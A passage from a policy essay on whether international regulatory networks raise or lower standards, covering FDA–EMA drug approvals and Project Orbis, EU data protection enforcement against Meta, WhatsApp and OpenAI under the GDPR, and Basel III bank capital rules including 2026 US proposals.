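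The EMA credits this agreement to cooperation, but the study does not compare it with an earlier period or a less cooperative pair of agencies. Agreement is also likely to be high when most applications succeed. Two agencies that each approved 90% of drugs, independently and at random, would agree 82% of the time. And high agreement does not show whether the shared standard is strict, because two lenient regulators could agree as often as two strict ones.

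When the FDA and EMA disagreed, it was most often because they drew different conclusions about whether the drug worked, sometimes from the same data. *EMA and FDA historically agree*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, notes that in eight cases the FDA at first declined a drug that the EMA had approved, and later approved it. In the end, the agencies disagreed on two drugs, which only the EMA had approved, so the FDA was, if anything, the stricter agency in this sample. The EMA often reviewed an application later, with additional trials or longer follow-up, and in those cases it was more likely than the FDA to give full approval or allow wider use.

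*New drug submissions in Canada* found five cases in which the Canadian regulator and the EMA had considered the same information. In two of them, the company withdrew its application in Canada, while the EMA approved the drug.

The drugs on sale in a region don't show how strict its regulator is. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, examined 814 approvals that the FDA gave to drugs for rare diseases from 2011 to 2023. By the end of 2023, the EMA had not authorised 271 of these, or a third, but it had refused only nine of the 271. Ding and colleagues conclude that companies never applied for most of the others, probably because they expected to earn too little in Europe.

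### Aducanumab and the value of a second opinion

The two agencies disagreed about aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, had stopped two large trials early because they seemed likely to fail. A later analysis suggested that patients on a high dose had declined more slowly in one trial, but not in the other. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug against the advice of its outside experts, because the drug cleared deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain, which the agency thought reasonably likely to help patients.

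In December 2021 the EMA's committee recommended refusing Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. It found that the trials conflicted, that nobody had established a link between clearing amyloid and patients improving, and that some patients' brain scans showed swelling or bleeding. Biogen withdrew its European application in April 2022 and announced in 2024 that it would abandon the drug. The EMA and the FDA had been sharing information for years, but the EMA still reached its own view.

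An independent second decision is valuable because the second regulator may catch the first one's mistakes. If each wrongly approves one in ten drugs that do not work, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve only one such drug in a hundred. If the second copies the first, both will approve one in ten. Real regulators fall in between, because they read the same trials and share many assumptions. A second decision also takes time, and patients can die waiting for a drug that works.

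A second regulator's opinion also makes political pressure less effective. A government that pressured its drug regulator to approve a favoured company's product could not count on other regulators to follow, and their refusals would be embarrassing. This check disappears if the other regulators have agreed to rely on the first one's assessment.

### Joint reviews and reliance

Regulators can share the work of assessing a drug mainly by reviewing it at the same time or by having one regulator wait and use another's assessment. Skerritt, Mayer and Francer (2025), in *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*, divide the second approach into reliance, where a regulator gives significant weight to a foreign assessment but makes its own decision, and recognition, where it accepts the foreign decision.

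The best-known joint review is Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019 for cancer drugs. Its partners, listed on FDA's *Project Orbis* page, are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. According to FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions*, the agencies discuss an application in regular calls and share their questions to the company, and the FDA shares its data analysis. Each agency then makes its own decision. But Skerritt and colleagues report that the most common type of Orbis application usually reaches the partner after the FDA has approved the drug, so the partner receives information but takes no part in the joint meetings.

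*Effect of Project Orbis participation by the Swiss regulator on submission gaps* (Zosso-Pavic, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study of what this does to a regulator's decisions. It compared Swiss applications for cancer drugs inside and outside Orbis in 2020 and 2021. Inside Orbis, companies applied in Switzerland a median of 33 days after applying to the FDA, compared with 168 days outside it. The Swiss review took about 236 days inside Orbis, compared with 314 outside.

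The Swiss regulator did not become noticeably more lenient. It approved 77% of Orbis applications and 76% of the others. It agreed with the FDA in 21 of 26 Orbis cases (81%) and 31 of 41 others (76%). The study presents this as an increase in agreement, but with so few cases, the difference amounts to about one decision out of the 26. When the Swiss disagreed with the FDA, they were often worried about trials without a control group or missing evidence that patients lived longer.

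Joint review can also help a regulator hold firm. In Citeline's *Project Orbis, 'Cluster' Calls Validate Global Regulators' Drug Application Concerns*, regulators from several countries said talking to colleagues had reassured them when they were struggling with a difficult application.

It is less clear whether Orbis selects especially good drugs. The FDA says it considers impressive results when choosing applications. *Clinical benefit, reimbursement outcomes, and prices of FDA-approved cancer drugs* (Jenei, Gentilini and colleagues, 2024) compared 81 Orbis approvals with the FDA's other cancer approvals over the same period. Where trials had measured survival, Orbis drugs added a median of 4.1 months and the others 2.7, but the difference could have been due to chance. *Assessing the Opportunity for an Accelerated Access Pathway*, a Canadian study from August 2026, cites newer research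 that found a greater benefit from Orbis drugs, especially those that also qualified for priority review.

Some countries make a second independent judgement after approval, when they decide whether the public health service should pay for a drug. England's assessment body recommended 6 of the 15 Orbis drugs it considered, Scotland's recommended all 14, and Canada's recommended 44 of 49, with conditions. A rejection limits how far a lenient approval can spread in practice, but it does not mean that the regulator was wrong, because these bodies weigh price as well as benefit.

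Regulators that decide separately can also converge on weak evidence. In *FDA first to global follow-on*, Kim, Urushihara and colleagues (2026) followed 36 cancer treatments that the FDA approved early, before any other regulator, from 2019 to 2023. Most of the main trials were small and had no comparison group. Nearly all measured whether tumours shrank, and none of those behind the FDA's approvals used survival as the main measure. By January 2025, the EMA had approved 28 of the 36, Australia 20 and Japan 15.

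The regulators that followed the FDA did some work of their own. The EMA often used later data, by a median of 136 days, and Japan's regulator ran its own analyses of Japanese patients. But where they used the same trials, they accepted the same measures of benefit as the FDA. If tumour shrinkage turns out to be a poor guide to survival for some of these drugs, several regulators will have made the same mistake after separate reviews.

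Recognition leaves even less room for a second opinion, so the rules on when a country may use it matter. Britain's fastest route takes 60 days, but it excludes drugs that are the first of their kind, drugs with only conditional approval elsewhere and drugs whose trials had no comparison group. These exclusions would have kept a drug like aducanumab out of the route. Skerritt and colleagues, who include staff of the drug company Eli Lilly, want Britain to limit several of them. They also object to New Zealand's proposal to require approval by two major regulators, which they say will make its route slower. Requiring two approvals is sensible because it protects against one regulator's mistake or loss of independence, but only if the second regulator did its own review.

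### When common standards rise and when they fall

A common standard is most likely to raise requirements when many members start with little or nothing, as they did on insider trading and, to a lesser extent, on bank capital in 1988. When drug regulators discussed cancer tests, however, they already had the same demanding rule, so almost any change the industry would propose would have loosened it. The same network could therefore raise standards in one field and lower them in another, depending on where its members started.

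It also matters whether members can demand more than the standard requires. They can under Basel, which is why the American leverage ratio was useful. ICH guidelines leave less room for this, because they are meant to let a company do one set of tests for every market, and a regulator that asked for an extra test would defeat that purpose. A cautious country therefore finds it harder to avoid the effects of a mistake in an ICH guideline.

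When standards were relaxed in banking and medicines, the regulated firms also supplied the measurements. Banks estimated the risk of their own loans, and drug companies ran the programme that tested the new mice. Regulators could have limited the damage by choosing the test substances themselves or by setting a minimum for the banks' estimates. Both steps need staff with the skill to challenge the firms' experts, and a network can help provide them if its members pool their staff for this purpose.

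A powerful member can stop a standard from falling too far, as the FDA did by insisting on a second species. But the other members then depend on that regulator staying strict. Countries in Orbis rely on the FDA's choice of drugs and its analysis, and many would struggle to replace either if the agency lost staff or independence. They would be safer if they kept enough of their own reviewers to notice if the FDA's assessments got worse.

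## Can a network overrule a lenient regulator?

Data protection authorities in the European Union also depend on one another's work, but they can overrule an authority that is too lenient. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment acts as lead authority in most cross-border cases against it. Many American technology companies chose Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) investigates Meta, Google and others on behalf of users across the EU. If another authority objects to the DPC's decision, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, can order the DPC to change it.

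The same arrangement takes power away from strict regulators. The French and German authorities normally cannot fine Meta under the GDPR themselves and have to work through the Irish regulator. A fair assessment of the system has to count the cases a stricter authority might have brought alone, as well as those in which the Board overruled a lenient one.

### How a case reaches the Board

Suppose a woman in Vienna thinks that a messaging app with its European headquarters in Dublin is misusing her data. She complains to the Austrian authority, which passes the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, usually those of every country where the app has users. They have four weeks to object. An objection has to explain what is wrong with the draft and how the draft would put people at risk. The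 DPC can then revise the draft or, if it disagrees, refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board.

The Board has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority, and can take a second month if the case is complex. If it still lacks two-thirds, a simple majority is enough. The DPC has one vote and no veto, and must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's. The company can challenge that final decision in the Irish courts.

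Unlike the Basel Committee, the Board does not need unanimity, so a lenient authority would have to persuade about half of its colleagues to block a stricter decision. But the Board normally settles only the points that other authorities have objected to, and they cannot object until there is a draft. If the lead authority never finishes its investigation, there will be no draft.

An authority that sees an urgent danger can impose a measure in its own country for up to three months and ask the Board for a lasting one. The Hamburg authority tried this in 2021 over Facebook's use of WhatsApp data, but the Board found no urgency and only asked the DPC to investigate.

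### Irish drafts that the Board made stricter

The first big dispute was over WhatsApp. The DPC began investigating in December 2018 whether WhatsApp told people enough about what it did with their data, according to *GDPR* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Two years later, the DPC sent the other authorities a draft decision. The draft proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Eight authorities objected, according to the Data Protection Commission (2022), and the DPC referred the dispute to the Board in June 2021. In less than two months, the Board found further breaches and told the DPC to raise the fine, taking into account the turnover of WhatsApp's parent, Facebook. The DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million and ordered it to correct the breaches.

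The dispute over Meta's advertising was more fundamental, because the authorities disagreed about whether the company's basic practice was legal. A company needs a legal ground for using personal data, such as consent or the need to fulfil a contract. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Facebook and Instagram moved their terms on personalised advertising into the contract that every user had to accept. The General Court of the European Union, in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025), traced the dispute to complaints that year by three people in Belgium, Germany and Austria, represented by the campaign group noyb. In its drafts, the DPC found that the complainants had not shown that Meta was wrong to rely on the contract. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, said this amounted to approving a way round the law, as Gadgets 360 (2021) reported. In December 2022 the Board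 rejected the DPC's analysis and required it to find that Meta had broken the law.

In the third dispute the DPC was already fairly strict. In 2020 the Court of Justice had struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. The DPC's draft of July 2022 would have ordered Meta to suspend Facebook's transfers, which threatened the company more than most fines would. But the draft proposed no fine, and four authorities objected. The Board agreed with them, and in May 2023 the DPC imposed the largest fine so far under the GDPR.

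| Case | Irish draft | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy notices (2021) | Fine of €30–50 million | Fine of €225 million |
| Facebook's advertising (2022–23) | Fine of €28–36 million; contract accepted as a ground | Fine of €210 million; contract rejected |
| Instagram's advertising (2022–23) | Fine of €18–23 million; contract accepted as a ground | Fine of €180 million; contract rejected |
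| Facebook's transfers to the US (2023) | Suspension of transfers, no fine | Suspension of transfers, fine of €1.2 billion |

These cases show that a network can overrule a lenient regulator. If the Board had not intervened in the advertising cases, the DPC's view of the contract would have governed Meta's advertising throughout the EU. But authorities refer only disputed cases to the Board, so these four decisions do not show how lenient the DPC usually was.

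### What the fines changed

By February 2026 the DPC had collected only €17.5 million of more than €4 billion in fines, or less than 0.5%, according to Business Recorder's *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (2026). Under Irish law, the DPC cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it, and large companies usually appeal first.

WhatsApp also challenged the Board's decision. In December 2022 the General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, refused to hear the case. It held that the Board's decision was only an intermediate step, and that WhatsApp could challenge only the DPC's final decision, in Ireland. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in February 2026. It held that the Board's decision directly affected WhatsApp because it left the DPC no choice about the breaches it covered. More than seven years after the investigation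 began, the case went back to the General Court, which still had to decide whether WhatsApp had broken the law.

WhatsApp welcomed the ruling and called the Board an "unelected authority", as The Irish Times reported in *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026). More litigation will probably delay payment further. But the Board can overrule regulators whose independence EU law protects, and that power would be hard to defend if no court could check its use.

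Even a fine that a company pays may not change what it does. WhatsApp's €225 million fine was less than its parent's average daily revenue in 2021. The order to correct the breaches mattered more, and WhatsApp published a longer European privacy notice that November. This gave people more information but not more privacy, as WhatsApp told users it was not changing how it handled their data. That may have been enough to comply, since the case was mostly about how clearly WhatsApp explained its use of data.

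Meta's response to the advertising decisions was slower and went further. In April 2023 it replaced the contract with another legal ground, its own "legitimate interests", which still did not require users' consent. That July, Norway's authority, which has no vote on the Board, used the emergency route to ban such advertising in Norway, and in October the Board told the DPC to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area. Meta then let users choose between consenting to personalised advertising and paying a monthly fee. Critics doubt that people can consent freely if refusing costs money, but users gained a way to refuse that they had lacked since 2018. The Board was not solely responsible, because a Court of Justice ruling in July had also weakened Meta's position. The case is still the best evidence that the Board changed a company's conduct, although the change took five and a half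 years.

The order on data transfers had hardly any lasting effect. Less than two months after the DPC announced it, the European Commission approved a new arrangement with the United States, which gave Meta a lawful way to continue the transfers.

### Ireland's challenge to the Board

In the advertising cases, the Board also told the DPC to open new investigations. Other authorities had complained that the DPC never examined whether Meta and WhatsApp used especially sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. Because it hadn't, the Board had no findings to correct. The DPC obeyed the rest of the decisions but challenged this instruction in court, arguing that the Board had no power to give it.

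The General Court ruled against the DPC in January 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's digest of the ruling, the Board may require a lead authority to widen its analysis, and if necessary its investigation, when a gap makes it impossible to know whether a company broke the law. Another authority must first raise a well-founded objection, and the EU courts can review the Board's instruction. The DPC could still appeal to the Court of Justice, the privacy professionals' association IAPP noted in *Court upholds EDPB's authority after challenge from Ireland's DPC*.

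The ruling makes it harder for a lead authority to protect a company by not investigating it. But the General Court added that the DPC can still set priorities among its tasks, and that only Irish courts can review how it does so. The Board can order an investigation, but it cannot provide the staff or decide which cases they handle first.

A new EU law, the European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), addresses some of these delays. A lead authority must send the other authorities a summary of the main issues within three months of confirming that it is in charge, and must share most new documents within a week. If the authorities disagree about the scope of a complaint-based investigation, the lead authority must ask the Board to settle the dispute at that stage, rather than after years of work. The lead authority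 does not have to do this for investigations it opens on its own initiative, as the DPC did with WhatsApp.

The lead authority normally has 15 months to produce a draft, and can extend that once by up to 12 months in a complex case. The WhatsApp draft, which took about two years, would have met the extended limit. A late draft is still valid and the law sets no penalty for the authority, but a court can consider the delay when a complainant sues for inaction. If the lead authority misses even the extended limit, an authority that had warned of an urgent need to act can act without it by imposing a temporary measure in its own country. These rules cover only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Matheson's guide, *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*.

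### The case for the Irish authority

The DPC has a reason to be lenient, since Ireland gets a lot of tax revenue and many jobs from the companies the DPC oversees. But some of what critics call leniency may be a shortage of staff or a fear of losing in court. Ireland has just over five million people, and the DPC handles complaints about services that hundreds of millions of Europeans use. It faces companies that can spend more on one case than a small regulator can in a year.

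Its legal caution looks more reasonable since March 2026, when two national courts annulled well-known GDPR fines within about a week. One was Luxembourg's €746 million fine on Amazon. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) reports that the court upheld most of the findings of breach but found that the regulator had not properly assessed Amazon's fault or whether the fine was proportionate. Such a mistake can undo several years of work even when the regulator is right about the law.

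The DPC has also changed companies' plans without fining them. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause training its AI models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using public posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop for good. These results came much faster than any of the Board's binding decisions.

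The Board deserves part of the credit for the €4 billion in fines that the DPC's defenders can also point to. Even measured from the top of each draft's range, the four decisions in the table raised fines by €1.7 billion. But no other authority objected to the DPC's drafts in two later cases, which ended in fines of €310 million for LinkedIn in 2024 and €530 million for TikTok in 2025. The DPC may have learned what its colleagues would accept, in which case the Board made it stricter without having to overrule it again. The lack of objections could also reflect the DPC's change of leadership in 2024, or its colleagues becoming less demanding.

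### How Italy lost its case against ChatGPT

In the ChatGPT case, a strict authority acted before the lead-authority system applied to OpenAI. OpenAI had no office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so there was no lead authority and each country's authority could act for its own residents, as several had done against Clearview. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a leak of users' data, the Italian authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there.

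Acting alone, the Garante won changes for ChatGPT users in every EU member state within a few weeks of its block. It set conditions on 11 April, and ChatGPT was back by the end of the month. OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and given people across the EU a form to refuse the use of their data for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. It had also introduced an age check.

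The Board created a task force in April 2023 to coordinate the national investigations. Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and Germany were also looking into ChatGPT. The task force's May 2024 report contained only preliminary views. By March 2026 no authority except the Garante had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, as the Cross-Border Data Forum noted.

In the meantime OpenAI had acquired a lead authority, the Irish DPC. OpenAI founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, a few days before the Italian block, and the DPC recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened formal proceedings three weeks earlier. It sent the DPC its evidence on ongoing breaches but continued to handle those it considered finished. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had started training its models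 without first identifying a legal ground, and had not reported the March leak to the Garante. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

OpenAI appealed to the civil court in Rome, which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that the company provide a bank guarantee. A year later the court annulled the whole decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It held that the Garante had lost the power to decide once Ireland took the lead, so it did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

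The court relied on a 2019 opinion in which the Board advised that if a company sets up in the EU during a proceeding, the case should pass to the new lead authority unless there has already been a final decision. The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing breaches, since the Board had written that the question arose "mainly" with those. The court took "mainly" to mean that the opinion could also cover finished breaches. It thought the Garante's distinction was impractical, because a court would have to work out what kind of breach had occurred before it knew which authority was in charge. It also noted that other authorities had already sent their ChatGPT files to Dublin.

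In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) accept that the Garante lost its power under this reasoning, but say the court never explained how the DPC could have gained it. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country. If a breach ended before that establishment existed, perhaps nobody can punish it. They give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU office. If DeepSeek opened one a month before the first fine, all of those cases might collapse.

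The court had good reason to want one authority in charge, and its rule would do less harm if the DPC could punish the earlier breaches. Even then, a company under investigation could choose a new regulator by opening an office, a form of regulatory arbitrage. The outcome would also depend heavily on how fast the first regulator worked. France's authority fined Google €50 million in January 2019, one day before Google made its Irish company responsible for Europeans' data, and that fine survived on appeal. The Garante, by contrast, took nineteen months to go from its block to its fine.

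When the judgment came out, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal. It temporarily removed the decision from its website, according to a notice on the page for its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). So far the network has made oversight of ChatGPT's launch weaker than it would have been if Italy had been free to finish its own case.

### Bank supervisors with someone above them

Data protection disputes are too few for a statistical test, but banking has better data on what happens when a higher body supervises alongside a local one or instead of it.

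In the United States, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same bank under the same rules. The schedule decides who comes next, so federal examiners are not assigned the worse banks. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners.

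Where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, banks failed more often and repaid less of the government aid they received. The study linked this leniency mainly to concern for the local economy and partly to a lack of resources. It found no sign that state examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of being hired by them. Similarly, an Irish authority may be lenient because it worries about local employment or lacks staff, without being corrupt.

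Federal examiners have an advantage over the Board because they visit the bank and read its files, while the Board mostly works from what the lead authority has collected. The European Central Bank (ECB) also has its own access, because it took over direct supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014. National supervisors kept the smaller ones.

Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) studied the transfer of some banks from national supervisors to the ECB by looking at companies that borrowed from several banks. If one lender moved to the ECB and another stayed with its national supervisor, the borrower was the same, so any new difference in the capital required for their loans probably came from the supervisor. Banks under the ECB had to hold more capital against loans to the same company. National supervisors had been more lenient with large banks than with small ones, and the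 ECB ended that.

The stricter supervision had drawbacks. The large banks' risk models became less informative, and some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks, much as Beck and colleagues found that it moved to countries outside supervisory agreements. Companies that borrowed mostly from banks under the ECB had lower sales, investment and employment. Some of the lost lending may have been unwise, so the slower growth is not entirely a loss, but borrowers still bore some of the harm from the stricter supervision.

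The loss of information resembles the danger that Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez modelled, in which local supervisors inspect less under a tougher central one. The ECB is not a direct test of the model, because it replaced the local supervisor in the lead role. The Board fits the model better, because the lead authority investigates and the Board decides. An authority that expects the Board to overrule it has some reason to keep its investigations narrow, and the Irish files on Meta had the gap that such an authority would leave. This doesn't prove that the DPC had that motive, since it may have wanted only to answer the complaints in front of it. But it suggests that the power to order a wider investigation matters at least as much as the power to raise a fine.

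### Changes to the law itself

The Board can overrule a regulator that applies the GDPR too leniently, but it cannot stop legislators from changing the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. Under one amendment, information about a person would no longer count as personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying that person, even if another company could. Another would confirm that companies may rely on their legitimate interests when they use personal data to develop AI. A third would give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach to the authorities, and require a report only when the risk to people is high.

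The Commission argues that the new definition follows a recent Court of Justice ruling and will save companies needless work. In a joint opinion in February 2026, the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators to reject it, because it went further than the ruling and would reduce the protection the GDPR gives. They supported some other changes, including the one on reporting breaches.

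Suppose an advertising firm keeps a browsing history under a code number and cannot find out whose it is. Under the proposed definition, the firm could argue that the GDPR does not apply to it. If the firm is right, a complaint will fail at the first step, however strict the lead authority is and however many other regulators object. The Board's opinion gives opponents of the change a respected source to cite, but Parliament and the member governments are free to ignore it.

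EU lawmakers have moved faster on AI. In May 2026 they reached a political deal on changes to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, as DLA Piper reported in *Innovation Law Insights* (2026). The deal did not cover the data protection amendments, which the Commission had put in a separate bill. If that bill passed as proposed, the DPC and its strictest critics on the Board would all have to apply the narrower law.

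## Can a network restrain a large member that wants weaker rules?

The European Data Protection Board can overrule its own members, although EU legislators can narrow the GDPR over its objections. The Basel Committee has no power to overrule its members. If the United States decides to require less capital from its banks, the other members can grade the American rules, complain about them and keep their own rules strict. Basel III has been a test of how much these responses achieve. The European Union departed from the first part of Basel III, and the United States is close to departing from the last part.

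### The 2017 agreement and the output floor

The first part of Basel III raised the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets that banks must meet. A bank can meet a high ratio with little capital if its own models assign low risk to its assets. The last part of the standard therefore dealt with how banks measure risk. Central bank governors and heads of supervision endorsed it in December 2017, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017). It restricted the figures that banks may estimate for their credit models and ended the use of models for operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud and computer failure.

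The agreement's best-known element is the output floor on banks' own models. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of $100 billion under the standard method and $60 billion under its own models. With a capital requirement of 8%, using its models would let the bank hold $4.8 billion in capital instead of $8 billion. Under the full floor, the bank must use a figure of at least 72.5% of the standard one, which raises the minimum to $5.8 billion. Banks can still benefit from building models, but the floor reduces the gain from optimistic ones.

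The Basel Committee estimated from end-2015 accounts that internationally active banks were €90.7 billion short of the capital the new agreement required. Big European banks had opposed the agreement most loudly, and the European Banking Authority put their shortfall at €36.7 billion. BloombergQuint's *Banks Emerge Winners From Final Post-Crisis Capital Rules* (2017) reported that banks immediately turned to lobbying the EU and the national policymakers who would put the agreement into law.

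The Basel III output floor was originally due to rise in steps from January 2022 to January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *Basel III finally finalized*. The Basel Committee later moved the start to January 2023, but by the end of September 2026, fewer than half of its members had finished implementing the final Basel III standards.

### What the peer reviews corrected

In the Basel Committee's peer reviews, an assessment team compares a member's rules with the Basel text and talks to officials and some of the member's banks. It then grades each part of the rules, and the rules as a whole, on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. The Basel Committee (2016) announced that December that it had reviewed every member's capital rules. Investment Executive reported that the teams had found more than 1,000 deviations and that members corrected most of them during the assessments.

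These corrections are some of the best evidence that a network without legal power can make rules stricter. Regulators changed their rules just before the Committee published their grades, which is hard to explain without the reviews. But a count of deviations gives a wording error the same weight as a large exemption, and a regulator awaiting its grade will probably fix the easy deviations first.

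The EU kept its large exemptions. A preliminary review in 2012 had criticised its draft rules and "touched a raw nerve" in Brussels, according to Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules*. The Basel Committee's full review, *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014), graded the EU "materially non-compliant" overall, the second-lowest of four grades. It found that the EU fully met the standard in eight of 14 areas and mostly met it in four others. The rules on banks' credit models were "materially non-compliant", mainly because of how they treated loans to governments and companies, including small firms. The lowest grade went to an exemption for certain derivatives, which spared banks from holding capital against the risk that the other party becomes less creditworthy.

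The United States received a better overall grade in the same month, "largely compliant", as Central Banking's *Basel Committee* reported. Two parts of its rules still got the third grade, because Congress had barred bank regulators from relying on the credit ratings that the Basel text uses. The EU's two worst grades also came from changes made by legislators, according to Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*. These deviations may have survived because regulators, who can amend their own rules when a foreign colleague points out a mistake, cannot repeal laws. The legislators also had no colleagues on the Committee who might have embarrassed them into changing the laws.

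In a reply carried by Mondo Visione, the European Commission defended the EU's choices, arguing that easier terms for loans to small firms protected growth and jobs. It also pointed out that the Committee had decided in September 2014 to make major changes to the derivatives requirement that the EU was failing to meet. The Committee welcomed the EU's promise to limit one of its concessions on government debt over time. The EU then reported on its own progress each year from 2016 to 2019, and the Committee did not publish a second full review of the EU's capital rules.

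### The American proposals of 2023 and 2026

In July 2023 the Federal Reserve and the other US bank regulators proposed a strict version of the 2017 agreement. It would have raised requirements for common equity tier 1, the best-quality capital, by an estimated 16% at the affected banks. A softer version in 2024 would have raised them by 9% at the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Neither version took effect. Pressure for a softer rule continued in Congress. In December 2025 nearly all the Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the regulators asking for a rule that would protect banks' safety without unnecessarily restricting credit.

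On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve Board considered three new proposals. One would apply the 2017 agreement to the largest banks. Another would lower requirements for most other banks. The third would change the surcharge, which is extra capital required of the eight banks whose failure would do the most damage. Six of the seven governors supported issuing the proposals. Michael Barr, who had led the Board's work on the 2023 version, dissented.

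The 6–1 vote makes the Board look more united than it was, because the governors were only deciding whether to ask for public comment. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), Vice Chair Philip Jefferson promised only to judge the final rules on their merits. Governor Lisa Cook was not yet sure that the lower requirements would follow risk more closely.

People have quoted several figures for the size of the cut, and each counts different changes.

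| Changes counted | Banks covered | Effect on required capital |
|---|---|---|
| New surcharge only | Largest banks | −3.8% ($33 billion) |
| All three March proposals | Largest banks | −2.4% |
| March proposals and new stress tests | Largest banks | −4.8% |
| The same, plus the looser leverage ratio | The eight surcharge banks | −6.0% ($60 billion) |

The first three rows measure common equity tier 1 capital, and the last measures tier 1 capital, which is slightly broader. Federal Reserve staff estimate the combined reduction for the whole banking system at about $117 billion, a little under 6% of the tier 1 capital that banks hold.

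If the new surcharge alone cuts requirements by 3.8% and the March proposals together cut them by 2.4%, the Basel III proposal on its own must raise them by roughly 1.4%. Most of the reduction therefore comes from changes to the US surcharge formula, annual stress tests and enhanced leverage ratio, which have long gone beyond the Basel minimum and which the United States is now trimming. Basel members are free to do that, so peer reviewers would have little to object to, even though banks would end up with less capital.

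### Barr's objections

In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026), Barr supported many parts of the package but counted more than 20 material departures from Basel III that would make American rules weaker. The most important departure concerns the capital banks hold against trading losses. Under the 2017 agreement, a bank may use its own model to calculate this capital, but the output floor limits how far the model can lower the requirement. The American proposal has no such floor and caps the requirement at the result of the standard method.

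The American version would let a bank use its own model or the standard method, whichever gives the lower capital requirement. Suppose the standard method gives $10 billion for a trading business. If the bank's model gives $5 billion, the bank would hold $5 billion, though under Basel the floor would limit that saving. If the model gives $12 billion, the bank would hold $10 billion instead of the $12 billion Basel would require.

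Barr also objected to a lighter penalty for risks on which banks have too little price data to build a reliable model. Another change would give all securitisations, which are bundles of loans resold in slices, the favourable treatment that Basel reserves for simple and transparent ones. Barr accepted that each departure might be defensible on its own, but thought that together they made the rules much weaker. If the United States dropped the floor, it would encourage other countries to do the same, which could lead to a "race to the bottom".

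The staff agreed that the new rules and the easier stress tests together would cut capital requirements for market risk, narrowly defined, by about 6%. But they said that capital requirements for trading would rise moderately if derivatives and the operational risk that comes with trading income were also counted. Both calculations can be correct. The narrow one is closer to what Basel's trading rules were meant to strengthen, while the broad one better reflects how much capital a trading bank would need overall.

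### The case for the American changes

Michelle Bowman, the Board's vice chair for supervision, argued in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026) that strict requirements on safe lending had restricted credit and pushed business to companies outside the banking system, where regulators have less control. Mortgages are the main example, and another governor, Christopher Waller, noted that most mortgage business had moved to such companies. If lower requirements bring some of it back to banks, the rules will be weaker but will cover more of the mortgage business.

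Bowman's second argument was that Basel's new requirements would make American banks hold capital twice for the same risk, because the stress tests already make them hold capital against projected trading and operational losses. The Board therefore proposed to raise the Basel requirements and reduce the losses projected in the stress tests, so that the two changes would roughly cancel out.

Bowman called the departures from Basel "modest" and tied some of them to American law. Since US regulators may not rely on outside credit ratings, the proposal lets banks assess for themselves whether an unlisted company is a sound borrower. The largest departure makes the American rules stricter by barring banks from using their own models for credit risk, which Basel permits. Such a ban would have prevented the wide differences in mortgage capital that American regulators found when they tested Basel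 II. Staff told the Board that the proposal was still stricter than Basel overall.

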